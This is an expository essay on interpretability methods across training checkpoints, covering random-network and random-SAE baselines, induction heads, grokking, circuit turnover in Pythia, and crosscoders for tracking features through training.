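Different measurements of the same network can also give different answers about whether structure exists before training, and so about what training added. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for readable features in the raw entries of a language model's activations, without an SAE. With random weights, none of 175 candidate features passed its threshold in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. But a broader pattern in the activations as a whole, which the paper calls an expanding envelope, was still there when the weights were randomized.

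### When the autoencoder is random too

The measuring tool can also produce patterns of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, determines when each feature fires, and the second half, the decoder, holds the features' directions. They compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

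- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move slightly, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained each version on 500 million tokens, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives the results for one common SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 features active at a time. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject such as Paris without altering other facts.

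| Measure | Trained SAE | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Probing | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 |

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 soft-frozen directions could reach a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. If that is right, the SAE got these scores without finding the model's features.

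The paper's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is a little too strong. Across three random seeds, ordinary SAEs were ahead by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The interpretability result is also less surprising than it looks, because automatic descriptions depend on when a feature fires, and a soft-frozen SAE can learn this since only its decoder is constrained. The frozen encoder is the harder test. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, though that is still a lot for an encoder with random weights.

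Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all from among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%.

A researcher who fits a new SAE to each checkpoint will probably get some features with good descriptions at every checkpoint, including step 0. The proposal to track SAE features through training therefore requires comparisons with both a random network and a random SAE.

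### Would an untrained maze solver look local?

Interaction locality comes from an intervention, so one might hope that it avoids these problems. It doesn't. A random network has real causes and effects, and disturbing one cell will really change others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists causal methods among those that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. (The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

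A toy calculation shows what could happen with locality, the share of a disturbance's total effect that falls in the neighbourhood. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an untrained network has 100 cells, and the neighbourhood of each contains 3, including the cell itself. We disturb one cell. The skip connection keeps an effect of 1 at that cell, and random mixing adds 0.5 spread evenly over all 100 cells, or 0.005 each. If the effects simply add, the score is

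(1 + 3 × 0.005) / (1 + 0.5) = 1.015 / 1.5 ≈ 0.68

An even spread would score 0.03. This network would look strongly local, at more than 20 times the geometric baseline, even though it has learned nothing about mazes. The trained TRM's high-level state reaches a similar multiple on Maze.

Learning to move information would lower the score. If training raised the mixing from 0.5 to 5, the score would fall to 1.15 / 6 ≈ 0.19. The network would be acquiring the long-distance communication it needs for a maze, but a researcher who expected locality to emerge would see it decline.

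The number of updates a measurement spans also affects the score. In the first version of the toy network, each update leaves two thirds of the concentrated effect in place and spreads the rest. After four updates, only about 20% is still concentrated at the source, and the score has fallen to 0.22. TRM makes four low-level updates for every high-level one on Maze. If a measurement of L spans all four and a measurement of H spans only one, H will look more local than L even in an untrained network. That ordering is the candidate signature, so it is important to check whether it holds at step 0.

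The toy network's score can't be used to predict a real network's. TRM has skip connections like any other transformer, and after training its low-level state scores 0.032 on Maze, against a geometric baseline of 0.026. Skip connections therefore don't determine the score, so it has to be measured. There is also some reason to expect puzzles to differ from language. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. They suggest that words for concepts are already sparse in text, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be sparse on the board.

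The measurement would take little work, since it means running the existing analysis on the same puzzles with a randomly initialized HRM or TRM. But Miyanishi and Morimura used the drop in accuracy to set the noise for Maze and Sudoku and to detect diluted signals, and an untrained network has almost no accuracy to lose. It would be better to fix the ratio of noise to signal, as they did for ARC-AGI, and use the same ratio at every checkpoint.

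The choice of random network also matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing among several, including fully randomized networks, networks with one randomized block and partly trained checkpoints, because each suits a different question. For HRM, one could randomize the high-level module and keep the trained low-level one to test whether H's locality depends on what the high-level module learned. This isn't possible in TRM, because the same weights update both states.

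### Idle patterns that change, and useful ones that don't

Some patterns behave as the premise requires. Guided backpropagation's maps looked much the same with random weights as with trained ones, so a trajectory would have been roughly flat. But many measurements depend on the size of the weights, and training changes that size. In the toy network, larger weights alone could explain why mixing grew from 0.5 to 5. The score would fall from 0.68 to 0.19 even if the weights were still random.

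Heap and colleagues found that Pythia models with re-randomized weights, which kept the overall scale of the trained weights, were closer to the trained models than the step-0 models were. The difference was clearest in the total size of the SAE coefficients in the larger models. They suspect that the scale of the weights explains it. Someone who compared only step 0 with the final checkpoint might attribute the whole change in coefficient size to learning, even though random weights of the right scale account for part of it.

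So the premise does not hold in general, and a changing curve is weak evidence for any measurement that is sensitive to the scale of the weights. To get a second curve for comparison, a researcher could replace every weight matrix at each checkpoint with random numbers of the same mean and variance and repeat the measurement. If the two curves move together, learned computation isn't needed to explain the change. If they separate, the arrangement of the weights matters, but the network still may not use the resulting pattern to produce its output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly calls passing a comparison with random networks "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can all pass it.

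The baseline can also make useful structure look like an artefact. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a network's architecture can be useful before training. For example, a randomly initialized convolutional network can learn to remove noise from a picture using only that picture, because its structure already favours natural-looking images. Heap and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a random transformer performs a basic computation when it preserves the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE might be describing this computation correctly.

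A maze solver could rely on its skip connections in the same way. If H stores the answer cell by cell, each cell's content must stay in place from one update to the next, and the skip connections keep it there from the start. H might score 0.58 both at step 0 and at the end of training. The locality would serve no purpose at step 0, because the states contain nothing worth keeping, but by the end the network might fail without it.

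## Whether a real mechanism must change during training

Miyanishi and Morimura's test also assumes that a real mechanism changes over training because training builds it. A maze solver whose skip connections keep information in place from the start would be an exception. But a serious argument supports this premise, and several of the best-understood mechanisms fit it.

### The argument from history

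In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay for The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who study only finished networks risk misunderstanding what they find. She compares this to the belief, held in Europe for centuries, that a bird felt honoured to host a cuckoo's egg in its nest. It is hard to see that the host is being tricked without knowing how cuckoos evolved. Similarly, a structure in a network may have lost its original function, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect of training that never had a function. Saphra recommends repeating every analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

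In the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, argue that interpretability should explain why training produced a mechanism. They trust a link between a mechanism and a behaviour once researchers have confirmed it throughout training and in different settings.

A network's output depends only on its current weights and its input. If two training runs ended with identical weights, the two networks would compute everything in the same way, even if their training histories differed. Whether a direction in the H state affects the answer therefore depends on the final checkpoint, and an intervention there can test it. Training history matters to this question only as evidence. Saphra grants much of this, writing that causal claims require interventions and that some simple claims need no history.

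Training history is necessary when a claim is about training. Saphra's co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers with different random seeds and found that they formed clusters that generalised differently. The natural explanation was that some runs were trapped in a worse region, but they could also have been slower runs on their way to the better cluster. Earlier checkpoints showed that the models at the centre of each cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued, although some other models crossed over.

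A model's training history can also reveal a weakness in the interventions. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an essay on Saphra's website, describes hypothetical attention heads that specialise in syntax early in training and later stop doing so. (An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that copies information between positions.) Removing these heads may still damage the network after it has stopped using them for syntax, because the rest of the network has become entangled with them.

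This is a problem for ablation, but a better intervention on the finished network can often detect it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how Pythia-1B predicts the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They measured how much more strongly the model predicts the correct closing bracket than a wrong one. Zeroing the outputs of all eight heads in the first layer lowered this score by 1.78 out of 3.56, while replacing each output with its average for that position lowered it by only 0.14. So most of the damage from zeroing came from removing a constant contribution, and very little came from losing what the heads had computed about the particular string. On brackets in natural text the two drops were much closer, at 2.28 and 1.69, so there the heads do supply information about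 the particular text.

### Induction heads

Biderman and colleagues call induction heads, which continue repeated text, a success story for the study of training. Suppose a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer labels each token with the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to the token labelled "preceded by Mrs", which is the start of "Dursley", and raises the probability that the same token comes next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

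*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss) to about 0.4, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Models with a single layer, which can't combine two heads in sequence, showed neither the abrupt rise nor induction heads.

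The models' predictions changed as one would expect from the mechanism. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted another "Dursley" instead.

The shared timing made induction heads a candidate explanation for in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues did not treat it as proof. A third development, such as the ability to combine layers, could have caused both changes, and they had only 15 checkpoints for their large models. Interventions gave stronger evidence of the heads' role. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning, and changes to the architecture that made the heads form earlier also made in-context learning emerge earlier.

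They also warn that further changes may occur after 5 billion tokens even though the score stays flat. The model keeps getting better at predicting the 50th token, so it may need additional mechanisms to keep predicting the 500th better by the same margin.

When induction heads form depends on the training setup. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size and context length predict the timing. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports that the induction circuit in OLMo 1B forms at about 23 billion training tokens, well after the window that Olsson and colleagues reported.

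### A circuit that forms before accuracy rises

A network can also build a mechanism long before its test accuracy improves. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon got the sums in its training data right but kept failing on new ones. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on new sums rose quite suddenly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

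The finished network places numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock. To add *a* and *b*, it combines their angles and scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is one of a few frequencies it has learned. The score is highest when *c* is the correct remainder.

Nanda and colleagues used this to build two *progress measures*, quantities that track a mechanism before it shows in the network's accuracy. The first measures how well the network does with only the learned frequencies. The second measures how well it can still do on the training sums from memory when those frequencies are removed. Both changed gradually while test accuracy was still low. The network built the circle algorithm first and then lost its memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped only in that last phase.

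This affects the proposal to check whether the reach of H broadens when accuracy jumps. If a maze solver learned like this network, most of the broadening would happen before the jump. A researcher who found no change at the jump could wrongly conclude that reach has nothing to do with solving mazes.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, the algorithm has three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a last group raises the probability of "Mary"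 or lowers that of "John".

The heads that carry out these steps change during training. Head 6 in layer 4 began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another task requires the model to give a later year than the one in the prompt. On that task, the main head for finding the next item in a sequence lost that role late in training, just as a head in the last layer took it up. Performance stayed about the same.

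To test whether the algorithm changed as well, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the network's performance passes through each step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they didn't shift dramatically when heads changed roles. Whether a mechanism looks stable therefore depends on what one measures. Someone tracking head 6 would see a mechanism appear and vanish, even though the algorithm formed and then stayed steady. The lack of change after it formed is not evidence against a mechanism here, since the network kept using the same one.

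Ji and colleagues found more turnover in the bracket task, using all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They removed one attention head at a time and measured how much the preference for the correct bracket dropped. A negative number means that the model did better without the head. The table gives the results for three heads in layer 7 at five points in training:

| Head | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
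|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 2 | −0.014 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.123 | 0.219 |
| Head 4 | 0.280 | −0.139 | 0.111 | −0.242 | −0.053 |
| Head 5 | −0.014 | 0.244 | 0.137 | −0.080 | −0.027 |

Head 4 changes sign three times. Some of the smaller values may be noise, since they come from one training run and one set of strings, but a swing from 0.280 to −0.242 is large compared with the other entries.

The circuit also became smaller. Ji and colleagues started from a disabled network and restored components one by one until the score recovered to 80% of its normal value. This took 24 components at step 1,000, then 22, 16 and 17 at steps 4,000, 16,000 and 32,000, and 13 at the end. The circuit could shrink even if no components dropped out, because fewer are needed to reach the threshold if the strongest ones become stronger.

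The network can reorganise while its score barely changes. The intact network scored 3.55 at step 32,000 and 3.54 at step 143,000, but its eight first-layer heads became much less redundant in between. At step 32,000, removing all eight together lowered the score by 2.80, while the drops from removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. At step 143,000, the two figures were 1.56 and 1.33.

All these mechanisms changed during training, which fits the premise. But researchers chose to study many of them because the network had visibly learned something, so they are a poor sample for deciding whether every mechanism must change. The premise is nearly true by definition for a learned algorithm, because training has to change the weights to create one. It is a much weaker guide to useful structure that the architecture supplies, or to a mechanism that formed before the first available checkpoint.

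### Neurons left over from early training

Class-selective neurons show that emergence is not enough for a working role. A neuron in an image classifier is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, scored this as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

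where μ_max is the neuron's mean response to its favourite class and μ_rest its mean response to the rest. A score of 0 means equal responses to all classes, and 1 means a response to only one.

They followed the score in ResNet-50, an image classifier with four blocks of layers, over 90 passes through the training data. Selectivity rose sharply in all four blocks during the first pass. It stayed high in the last block but fell within a few passes in the first three, though not to zero.

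In those three blocks of the finished network, removing the most selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones. Removing selective neurons did more damage in the early training passes than later, but still less than random removal. The selective neurons in these blocks were therefore never causally effective by the standard of a matched random alteration, even when selectivity peaked.

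Ranadive and colleagues then added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. When the penalty applied from the start, the network was markedly less accurate throughout training. When it began after the first pass through the data or later, accuracy barely fell. They conclude that selective neurons help the network start learning and that those in the finished network are mostly leftovers from that stage. Another possible explanation is that almost any interference during the first pass harms the network, since strongly rewarding selectivity in the early passes also made it much worse.

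In ResNet-50, selective neurons seem dispensable rather than damaging to performance, as Biderman and colleagues describe them, because suppressing selectivity after the early passes left accuracy almost unchanged. Earlier studies found that accuracy sometimes improves without selective neurons. Throughout training, however, removing selective neurons from the last block did more damage than removing random ones.

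Selectivity would easily pass Miyanishi and Morimura's test because it emerges while the network is learning fastest and reorganises across layers. Its later fall is a useful clue that its role changed, but researchers needed ablations to show in which blocks the neurons matter.

### Could the test ever fail?

Some measurements stay flat during training. Xu counted *attention sinks*, heads that attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, in three language models of about a billion parameters. The first two layers had none at any checkpoint, while a large share of the heads in most later layers became sinks. Other variables can be read from the activations before training starts. Ji and colleagues could predict bracket nesting depth from Pythia-1B's activations at step 0 with an R² of 0.864 (1 would be perfect). The R² for the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket rose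 from 0.034 to 0.684 during training. Nesting depth is part of the standard algorithm for this task, so a network can start with information that it later needs.

Most quantities change during training, some for reasons that have little to do with any particular mechanism. *PolyPythias* measured how much linguistic representations shift between neighbouring checkpoints. The shift peaked around step 2,000, when the learning rate reached its maximum, and then declined roughly in line with it. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update, so a measured shift can simply reflect the learning-rate schedule.

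Even a signature that changes in step with causal importance can be uninformative. Ji and colleagues measured the *Fisher trace* for each of Pythia-1B's 144 heads and MLPs, which is how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in that component's weights. It fell in every component during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and later rose again, including in the 118 components outside the bracket circuit. From checkpoint to checkpoint, changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the damage from removing that component. But the correlation was 0.50 when they used the median damage across all components instead, so most of the relationship reflects a trend across the whole model.

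Measurements like this one will almost certainly change during training whether or not the component belongs to the mechanism, so a change is very little evidence that it does. It would be much easier to refute a prediction that the reach of H will broaden by a specific amount, in a specific part of training, and by more than in a network with rescaled random weights.

### Jumps that depend on the metric

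Kendiukhov reviews a dispute over whether sudden new abilities in language models are real or a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. A strict metric like exact accuracy can stay near zero while the model improves steadily, and then rise sharply.

Mazes are especially prone to this. Suppose a solver has to mark 110 cells to draw a complete path, and each cell is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole path is right is *p*¹¹⁰, which is 0.4% at *p* = 0.95, 33% at 0.99, and 90% at 0.999. Accuracy on complete paths would therefore jump dramatically while accuracy on individual cells improved modestly. Real errors aren't independent, but they produce the same kind of effect.

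Kendiukhov also reports that other studies found sharp jumps even with continuous metrics, so not every jump is an artefact. Researchers studying HRM or TRM should plot both cell accuracy and complete paths before testing whether reach broadens at a jump.

Sparse checkpoints create the same problem. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that Xu counts as attention sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, and Xu calls this a sharp phase transition. But a gradual increase in attention to the first token across all heads could look the same, because a head counts as a sink only once that attention passes a threshold, and the checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training run. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found even Pythia's checkpoints too sparse around the formation of induction heads, and its experiments instead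 used a small transformer trained from scratch with frequent checkpoints.

### The problem of hindsight

Researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues had to know which frequencies the network would end up using. Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm at the end of training and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints, going back to the point where all the required types of head had appeared. This approach works well for finding when the final mechanism formed but poorly for finding what the network did before that, because a different early algorithm would show up only as a low score for the final one.

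Choosing a head by its final score can also make noise look like emergence. Suppose 128 heads have scores that start at zero and wander at random. At the end of training, a researcher picks the head with the highest score, which will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above average. If they plot that head's score across earlier checkpoints, it will on average rise steadily from zero and reach half its final value halfway through training, even though no head has become specialised.

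Xu avoided this by screening every head separately at each checkpoint. In all three models, about two thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit already passed the screen within the first 2% of training. Many other heads also passed early but later dropped out, so the circuit was less stable than it would seem from that fraction alone. Xu measured the overlap between the early and final circuits as the number of heads they shared divided by the number in at least one of them, and found only 0.29 to 0.33. For example, if an early circuit had ten heads and the final one six, with four in common, the early circuit would contain two thirds of the final heads, but the overlap would be 4/12, or 0.33.

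Ablations showed that some heads still contributed to induction after leaving the screened circuit. Heads that turned into attention sinks did not, but heads that turned into detectors of repeated tokens did, because finding an earlier occurrence of the current token is part of the task. The screen had missed these detectors, so only part of the measured reorganisation was a change in the mechanism.

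Another of Xu's results still depends on hindsight. Xu tracked a statistic that describes how varied a head's outputs are, and it was already elevated in each sampled head by the time that head first qualified as an induction head. But all the sampled heads were in the final circuit, so the result doesn't show how often the statistic is also elevated in heads that never join it.

Interaction locality is less exposed to this problem than SAE features, because the puzzle fixes the neighbourhoods in advance and anyone can compute the score at any checkpoint. The ordering of H and L is more exposed because it stood out among many possible comparisons in finished networks.

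### Timing across seeds

Such changes happen at similar times across the extra runs in *PolyPythias*. In nearly all of them, accuracy and the readability of linguistic variables began to improve around step 1,000, and most readability scores levelled off by about step 10,000.

The same study sorted checkpoints into five stages, using only statistics of the weights such as their overall size. At 160 million parameters, the transitions came on average at steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, and the spread across seeds was at most 1,600 steps. The 410-million-parameter models were much less regular. Their first transition came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, even after excluding two outlier runs whose loss had spiked. Those two runs left the usual sequence of stages long before their test scores got worse.

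None of this shows that the same circuits formed at the same times, because *PolyPythias* didn't trace circuits in each seed. But *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found little variation in the timing of induction heads across three seeds, in each of six combinations of batch size and context length. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the expected kinds of head in a small model's induction circuit in all four seeds.

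But similar timing doesn't guarantee the same implementation. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer can build an induction circuit from any of three pairs of heads, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that the starting weights influence which pair forms the circuit. Large starting weights outside a pair's own circuit sometimes helped that pair, apparently by holding back a competing one. Finished models also behave differently. In *PolyPythias*, models that differed only in their seed had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

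*PolyPythias* points out that very regular timing also has a drawback. If a circuit and a change in the weights both appear around step 1,000 in every run, comparing runs can't show whether one depends on the other. Runs in which they appear at different times would be more informative, and if the seeds don't produce any, researchers have to create them by intervening in training.

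## Following one feature from checkpoint to checkpoint

A researcher can look up an attention head by its position, such as head 6 of layer 4, at every checkpoint, but can't find a feature this way because training can change the feature's direction without changing what the network computes.

Suppose a layer produces the activation *h* and the next layer multiplies it by weights *W*. If *R* is a rotation and *R*ᵀ is the rotation that undoes it, then

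*Wh* = (*WR*ᵀ)(*Rh*)

If training rotates a layer's activations and adjusts the next layer's weights to match, the output stays the same. Two checkpoints can therefore hold the same feature along different directions, and nothing in the weights identifies which directions match. Anyone who plots a feature's trajectory has to solve this *correspondence problem* first, because otherwise the points on the curve may belong to different features.

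Interaction locality largely avoids the problem because the patching score uses only the lengths of changes in the activations, which rotation preserves. But rotation can affect the SAE features that Miyanishi and Morimura ablate.

### A feature that only seems to emerge

Imagine that a maze solver has the feature "dead end ahead" at three checkpoints, always at strength 1, while its direction turns. A researcher fits a dictionary to the last checkpoint and applies it to all three. The dictionary picks up only the part of the feature that lies along the final direction, which is the cosine of the angle between the two:

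| Checkpoint | Angle to final direction | True strength | Strength in the final dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80° | 1 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 40° | 1 | 0.77 |
| Last | 0° | 1 | 1.00 |

The network had the feature all along, even though the curve climbs from 0.17 to 1.00 as if the feature were emerging. A new probe trained at each checkpoint would find it every time. The same dictionary would also miss any feature that disappeared before the end of training.

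In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) measured emergence by training an SAE on the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applying it to 25 checkpoints. The training data were the model's activations on 26,074 exam questions from MMLU and a harder version of it. A language model labelled the SAE's features with concepts such as "Newton's Laws Applications". Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose in bursts, fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, jumped by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99%.

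Sawmya and colleagues interpret this as a gradual accumulation of knowledge, but rotation could produce much of the same curve. The high value at the end is also nearly guaranteed, because only features that fired on the last checkpoint's activations were labelled. And since Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, an active physics feature probably reflects the question's topic rather than an ability to answer it.

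They were more careful when they compared models of different sizes. For each smaller model, they used Procrustes alignment, which finds the matrix *W*, restricted to rotation-like maps, that minimises ‖*XW* − *X*₁₂‖, where *X* and *X*₁₂ hold the smaller and larger models' activations on the same questions. After alignment, models below 200 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the concepts, and the 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%. This sharp threshold may partly reflect how well the alignment works at each size, since other studies find plenty of interpretable features in Pythia-160M. Still, the same alignment would have been easier to apply between checkpoints, because their activations all have the same number of dimensions, and it would have removed any rotation shared by all the features.

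### Carrying a dictionary forward

Neighbouring checkpoints are usually similar, and Xu, Huang and colleagues use this to follow features in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024). They show that one training step moves an activation by at most about *ηLG*, where *η* is the learning rate, *G* bounds the size of the gradient, and *L* bounds how strongly the activation responds to the weights. An SAE that fits one checkpoint should therefore nearly fit the next.

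Their method trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one's weights and trains it briefly. On Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens and each later one only 5 to 15 million. A feature keeps the same index across checkpoints. In the maze example, the SAE's direction for "dead end ahead" would turn along with the feature, and the measured strength would stay at 1.

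This works as long as the activations don't move too far between checkpoints. The bound applies to a single step, but most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

Xu and colleagues found features at step 0 that respond to a single token, such as "century", along with a lot of noise. Features for broader concepts formed later, including one that came to respond to several expressions connected with user authentication. Some early features also became narrower. A feature for the word "firm" at first fired on both "hold firm" and "law firm", but by the end only the company sense remained among its top examples.

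Whether that is still the same feature depends partly on definition. Each SAE inherits the feature's index, so the index stays the same even if the feature switches to a different word. To test whether the order of training mattered, Xu and colleagues started from the last checkpoint and worked backwards, and the overall pattern was similar. The forward order therefore probably didn't create the pattern, but both versions rely on inheritance, so the test can't show how much continuity inheritance adds.

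They also devised a measure of feature formation that rotation cannot affect. For each feature they took the 25 examples that activate it most at the end of training and computed, at every checkpoint *t*,

*M*(*t*) = average similarity among those examples − average similarity among random examples

Similarity is the cosine between two activations from the same checkpoint, so rotating both leaves it unchanged. For concept features, *M* mostly rose gradually. The measure still depends on the last checkpoint, which determines the examples. It also failed early in the training of a small GPT-2 model, when nearly all activations pointed the same way for a while. Both averages were then close to 1, and *M* fell to almost zero for every feature at once.

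The directions kept drifting after the features' meanings had settled, so rotation is a practical concern even for features that appear stable judging by their top examples.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A *crosscoder* handles the correspondence problem by learning a single set of features for several checkpoints together. It reads the activations that all the checkpoints produce for the same token and computes one shared list of coefficients *z*. Each feature *i* then has a separate direction *d*[*i*, *c*] at each checkpoint *c*, and the crosscoder rebuilds that checkpoint's activation as *h*[*c*] ≈ Σᵢ *zᵢ d*[*i*, *c*]. Training minimises

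Σ_c ‖*h*[*c*] − Σᵢ *zᵢ d*[*i*, *c*]‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ Ω(*zᵢ* ‖*d*[*i*, *c*]‖)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors at every checkpoint. In the second, Ω grows with its input, so the term penalizes using a feature where it doesn't help.

The length ‖*d*[*i*, *c*]‖, called the *decoder norm*, indicates when the feature emerged. If a checkpoint lacks the feature, a nonzero direction for that checkpoint would add both error and penalty, so training pushes the norm towards zero. The rotating "dead end ahead" feature would have norms of about 1, 1 and 1 at the three checkpoints, with a different direction at each. A feature that emerged during those checkpoints might have norms of 0, 0.4 and 1.

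In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. Their largest crosscoder had 98,304 features and covered a middle layer of Pythia-160M. Another, trained on Pythia-6.9B, had 32,768. To test the decoder norm, they trained a probe at each checkpoint to predict when a feature fires. The probe's error had an average correlation of −0.867 with the norm, so features with larger norms were generally easier to read from the activations.

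The features fell into two broad groups. *Initialization features* were present at step 0, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. *Emergent features* mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at very different times afterwards. Some appeared abruptly and others grew slowly. Most emergent features persisted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

A typical feature's direction also turned by nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000, then rotated much more slowly. A dictionary fitted to the final checkpoint would therefore miss most of what happened before step 1,000, even for features present from the start.

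Ge and colleagues describe training as two phases. In the first, the model mainly learns how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. Its predictions soon matched these frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value possible from those frequencies alone. In the second phase, the model forms the sparse features that lower the loss further. The same transition appeared in two more Pythia-160M runs with different seeds and in a GPT-2 model.

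The evidence that complex features come later is weaker. A language model rated 100 emergent features for complexity from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated at 0.309 with when the features peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Some types of feature appeared in a clearer order. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features for repeated sequences and for broader contexts appeared mostly between 10,000 and 100,000.

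Ge and colleagues also checked whether the features affect behaviour. One task was to choose the right verb after phrases like "The teachers near the desk", where the nearest noun differs in number from the subject. They estimated each feature's contribution from gradients and then removed the highest-ranked features. On most tasks, a few tens of features were enough to destroy or restore performance. On the verb task, removing random features had far less effect. Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk", and three different features were the largest contributor at different points in training. This is good evidence that training reorganises features the model uses.

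### When a feature becomes important

A decoder norm measures how strongly a feature is present at a checkpoint. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026) wanted to know when a feature matters for a particular task. They trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. They chose the checkpoints around changes in accuracy or in the activations. The Pythia checkpoints came after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens.

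Their tasks test whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject. For each example they define

*m* = log *p*(wrong verb) − log *p*(correct verb)

The *indirect effect* (IE) of a feature is *m* with the feature set to zero, minus *m* without the change. A positive value means that the feature was helping the model choose the correct verb. The *Relative Indirect Effect* of feature *i* at checkpoint *c* is its share of the total across the checkpoints:

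RelIE[*i*, *c*] = |IE[*i*, *c*]| / Σ_k |IE[*i*, *k*]|

where *k* runs over all the checkpoints in the set. If a feature's effects are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, those are also its relative effects. If they are 1, 3 and 6, the relative effects are the same, so the ratio doesn't measure how important the feature is overall. It also ignores the sign. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next would look equally important at both.

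In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" lost importance during training, with relative effects of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at three successive checkpoints. A feature for prepositions gained importance, with relative effects of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Bayazit and colleagues see a general shift from features that detect particular tokens towards features for grammatical categories. The shift continued between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, although accuracy on the task had stopped improving. A feature for "man" had relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, which is harder to explain. It may have lost importance and then regained it, or other features may have served the same function at the middle checkpoint.

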